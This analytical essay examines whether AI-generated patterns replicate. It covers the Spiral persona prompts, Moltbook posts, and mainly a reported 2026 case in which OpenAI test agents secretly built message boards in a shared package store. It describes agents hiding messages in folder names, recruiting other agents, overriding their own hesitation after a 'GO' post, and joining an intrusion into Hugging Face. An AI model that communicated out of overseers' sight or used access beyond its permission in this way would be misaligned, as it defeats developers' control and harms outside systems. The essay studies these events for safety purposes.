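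The timing fits this explanation well. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise in early April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, shortly after OpenAI updated that model on 27 March. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for a few days. However, a text that depended on GPT-4o to reproduce would also spread more easily after an update that favoured it and decline once the model was gone. One user seems to have used only DeepSeek, another company's chatbot, starting in early April. A change to ChatGPT can't explain that case directly, though Lopez considers it atypical.

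Some of Lopez's own evidence favours independent origins. Users were upset when they found that other people had posted insights they had thought were private, and they suspected theft. This is what we would expect if the model had given similar material to people who had never read one another's posts.

Lopez also gave several models a message written mostly in emoji by one of these characters, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave overlapping interpretations about free thought and connection. Kimi-K2 interpreted it quite differently, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. The partial agreement shows that models can share associations with these symbols without getting them from another chat.

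A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* suggests how training could have produced the habit. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data, and some users respond to it very enthusiastically. A model trained to win approval or keep people talking would learn to produce more of it when a conversation turned spiritual. The users were also self-selected. The strongest predictors Lopez noticed included an interest in mysticism and heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, and only people who chose to post could appear in the sample.

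### Applying the four tests

Neither case passes all four tests for a self-sustaining pattern:

| Test | Crustafarianism on Moltbook | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | present after the shutdown, at a third of its earlier share | users revive characters in new chats and on other models |
| Causation | not shown | some prompts work, but with no control |
| Spread | 153 posts, with no record of who copied whom | many accounts, some apparently independent |
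| Inheritance | not tested | not tested |

Turnover is easier to establish than the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive before the end of the 40 days, so anything that lasted on Moltbook had to continue after most participants became inactive. But old posts stay on the server whether or not anyone reads them. Spores can also rebuild a character after a chat ends, but only if a user chooses to load them.

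The best evidence of causation on Moltbook concerns the heartbeat checklist, which the platform's designers supplied. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after changes to the platform's instructions. When a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. The comparison had no control group, and post volume often swung widely for other reasons. But advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist, so the checklist seems to shape what agents do. It doesn't replicate itself, because every agent downloads it from the server and none passes it on.

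A test for inheritance would be the most informative one for the Spiral Personas. Two characters may both talk about spirals because of the model, but an odd misspelling or an invented name that recurred across different users' prompts would be hard to explain without copying. Hintze used such an error to show inheritance in small language models. Lopez and Douglas describe many shared themes but don't follow an arbitrary detail through successive prompts.

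### What the public record leaves out

A Moltbook post about a lobster god could come from an owner's instruction, a personality file or another agent's post, and the public record would look the same in each case. Li had no posts of known origin to check the timing method against, and a larger sample wouldn't provide any.

For the chatbot characters, the number of chats that never led to a post is unknown. Lopez cites an estimate of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them met such a character independently, there would be 1,900 cases, enough to produce a large collection of Reddit accounts without any transmission. If those users then found one another's forums, their language could become more alike even though the characters had separate origins. People with the same interests also read the same forums, so a new case among readers of a posted prompt doesn't show that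 the prompt caused it.

A text can replicate even when people choose to copy it, as religious texts do. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that many users post the texts because they believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble. If so, the users' beliefs are part of how the texts get copied, and a theory of how the texts spread has to explain why some persuade people and others don't. Lopez replies that a user's good motives don't make the pattern any less parasitic. That may be true, but the motives still help explain why the texts spread. If these users would have spread almost any text about an awakened machine, the particular prompts and characters contribute little to their own survival.

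## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training and testing built a shared message board and used it to pool their work. They also got past technical restrictions and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The board left a much better record than Moltbook. Investigators could read most of its messages and the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next, so they could often see where an agent had got an idea.

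### A request for a missing file

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for all of them. OpenAI's technical report traces the first board to this store. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the documents for a spreadsheet task happened to write a file there. On 12 May, an agent with a different task needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

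The task was impossible because the team had forgotten to upload a file, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and began adding their own. The agents shared a login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they could read and write notes without breaking in.

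The note of 12 May was addressed to other agents, but many later ones were not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised communication usually began when an agent stored a note as external memory. Other agents that found the note often realised they could use the same place to collaborate. A shared board could therefore start from a note that was not meant for other agents.

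### Cleared and rebuilt

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI repaired it on 6 July by replacing it with a fresh copy, which had the side effect of deleting all the messages. One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. They now created folders instead of writing files, and put the messages in the folder names.

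The main source on this second board is an investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say the founder was an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had been creating test folders to see whether they could help with the task. Seven hours after discovering that it could create folders, it had concluded that the task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents were using the same store, and it posted a request for ideas. Agents had opened a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, but the founder did not know about it.

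### From one agent to about 1,200

Three hours after the founder's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, which means the number of agents had doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed, and after six hours there were 76 agents, compared with the roughly 2,800 there would have been at the earlier rate. The early surge may have come from agents that were already exploring the same part of the store. Numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

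By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests had used the board and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Excluding files, 53% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were for sharing information or ideas, 27% were for asking questions or making requests, and 5% were for coordinating work.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, which it used to avoid repeating work. It then began to delegate, sending roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that traced back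 to it.

Agents took on different roles. Some investigated technical problems, some searched for information and others coordinated. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own task but would produce useful results for the others.

They also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and some files had an "owner", the only agent supposed to change them. In one case a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It found a precedent on the board, announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, then went ahead because none had arrived.

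### Conventions that agents invented and copied

Even with such good records, it is hard to tell copying from repeated invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent introduced the same idea because the main list had become too long. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent came up with it independently. Since most of the agents were copies of one model, two of them could easily reach the same solution to the same problem.

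The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours later. An agent inspected another agent's inbox and, in the investigators' paraphrase, reasoned that it would use "this new convention". It then created its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries.

Signed messages spread faster. On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents began attaching cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that messages came from the holder of a particular key. Nineteen agents posted keys within about two and a quarter hours, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing.

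Agents began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list in the tool that most agents used to read the store. The investigators collected messages by searching for this prefix, so the messages in their data would all have it even if other messages didn't. But they also examined the store's other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found none that looked like deliberate messages. The two messages they quote from the earlier July board don't have the prefix. These findings suggest that agents learned it from the main board, although some could have invented it themselves because it was useful.

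### How the board ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended these runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI may have shut down the tests without realising what the agents were doing. Activity fell sharply, and the remaining agents did not restore it to its earlier level.

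Later agents could find the messages because they stayed in the store. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests. The company reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the main model and its relatives, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. The shutdown removed most of the board's active members. OpenAI then removed the package store, which held the board's messages, from the agents' research environment.

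### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed a list of seven questions with them. It could also redact the results, though they say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover how the first board arose in training. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so the account of what happened in May comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

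Their record of the second board is much fuller. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one. However, they selected nearly all their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so those transcripts can't show how participants differed from the much larger number that never joined.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read millions of words of transcripts. It made errors, some of which they missed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the intrusion were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the events with the main model, whose weights OpenAI has locked away even from its own researchers.

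### Why the agents built a board

Shared difficulty mattered to which tasks the agents discussed. The cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because an agent that can't solve its task also works longer and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did. Difficulty also doesn't explain why a stuck agent would ask for help instead of guessing or giving up.

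The usefulness of stored notes explains more of this. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents each had a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. Two of them held complementary halves of one calculation. The prompts presented the store as the agent's own and never mentioned other agents. When the store was shared, those two agents both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. With private stores, the figure was zero both times.

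The result depended on one ordinary sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with that sentence but in only one run without it, because each agent then looked at the store just once, before the others had written anything. The agents on OpenAI's board ran for hours or days and had many chances to look again. But the experiment's arithmetic tasks named the two missing values, so an agent could recognise the entry it needed. The experiment shows that leftover notes can link agents that don't know about one another, but not that the agents mean to communicate.

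A single note can be enough to start agents communicating. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared folder that their instructions didn't mention. The researchers had left a note there in which a fictitious agent asked for data, and agents running on the most capable models began to communicate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one configuration line listing a shared board was enough to start agents coordinating on it. Researchers supplied the first step in both experiments, so the results are evidence about how a board grows but not about how one first appears.

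The number of agents helps explain that first step. If one stuck agent in 10,000 would leave a request in shared storage, a laboratory running five agents would almost never see this, but among 20,000 agents the chance of at least one request would be about 86%. Copies of one model may also be unusually good at understanding one another's notes. Wijk and colleagues were surprised that agents understood very terse messages at once, and suggest that the agents' similar models and tasks gave them shared context.

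OpenAI's explanation also includes a habit its models learned in training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, then made this more likely. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from the official tool.

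The evidence for this is suggestive. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training may have changed what agents shared more than how often they communicated. But if the first board was gaining useful material during that run, agents would have had more to share even if their weights had not changed. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had no multi-agent training.

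Differences between models give the idea some independent support. In another experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues told agents that a message board existed but didn't ask them to use it. Google's Argon 4 did only slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when working alone, yet groups of Argon agents posted about 29 messages per run and groups of Fable agents about five. The groups had the same tasks and board, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. Multi-agent training could be the cause, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

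### Was the second board an independent origin?

By three measures, the second board started independently of the first. No messages survived the July replacement, the new board used a different method, and the founder's reasoning shows it working out the idea for itself.

However, replacing the store didn't change the models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt the board had been trained while the first one existed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the main model's training to 11 June and notes that the model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. If using the board helped agents to earn rewards, training would have strengthened their tendency to use it, and that tendency could have survived in the weights after the messages were gone.

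The two boards that appeared within five hours on 8 July don't settle the question either. The founder of the second didn't know about the first, but agents with the same weights may have built both. The two boards also can't count as separate trials of how often agents with no such history would build one. The May board is better evidence of a first appearance, but it was unseeded only in the weak sense, because the models had learned from text full of message boards.

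Similar boards have appeared elsewhere. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a reconstruction of about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more such sites. These cases may share a cause in OpenAI's training, but according to the law firm Steptoe, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute also turned a public code repository into a message board. Most of those agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The habit is therefore not unique to OpenAI's models, though it may depend on kinds of training that the companies share.

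### Applying the four tests to the board

The board is a stronger example of inheritance than Crustafarianism or the Spiral Personas. One agent made an inbox of the same kind as one it had seen, and gave that inbox as its reason. Later agents picked up signing from earlier ones. These variations passed from one user to the next, but they changed habits within a single board. No board passed its features to another, unless the weights carried them.

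There is also good evidence that messages changed what agents did. One agent paused because it judged its next step unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When news of the Hugging Face intrusion spread, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. Some of this happened because similar agents responded alike to the same news. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the investigators found that 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored, but only 21 showed a wish to help other agents. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

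The board only partly passes the test of turnover. The founder handed over its work, and newcomers learned conventions from agents that had stopped. But the messages remained because nothing deleted them, as with the long-lived artifacts in *TerraLingua*, and activity collapsed when most of the coordinators stopped at the same time.

Use of the board spread from agent to agent, and agents built a new board after OpenAI had cleared the old one. But the agents did not reproduce, and OpenAI launched every new agent, paid for the computing and ran the store that held the messages. An agent could recruit only agents that were already running, so the board's growth can't show whether a population like the one in Crawley and Tanaka's threshold model would have grown on its own.
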